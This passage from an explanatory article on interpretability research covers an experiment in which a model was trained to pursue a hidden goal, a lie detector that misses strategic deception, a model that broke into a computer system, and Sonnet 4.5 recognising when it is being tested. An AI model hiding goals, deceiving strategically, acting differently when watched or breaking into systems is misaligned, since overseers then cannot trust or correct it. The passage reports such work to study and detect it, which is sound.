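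But the ambitious programme had also been trying to improve a score, the error in rebuilding a model's activity. This was a worse score, because lowering it did not show researchers what the model was doing or how to make it safer. A task can test understanding directly. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, had already emphasised usefulness, describing the purpose of understanding mechanisms as reaching concrete scientific and engineering goals.

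The teams' current work also differs from ordinary behavioural testing. Anthropic looks inside its models more often than before because their outputs have become a poorer guide. It still uses the older methods too, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included new work on sparse autoencoders. A team that finds out why a model broke into a computer system works much as Watt did on the steam engine, by measurement and without a general theory.

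It is harder to know whether tools tested on today's models will work on later ones. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie. It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the task when they find one. Even the Sonnet 4.5 result has this difficulty. Researchers have to check that subtracting the vector stopped the model from recognising tests and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way, and a proper check requires finding out what the vector does inside the network.
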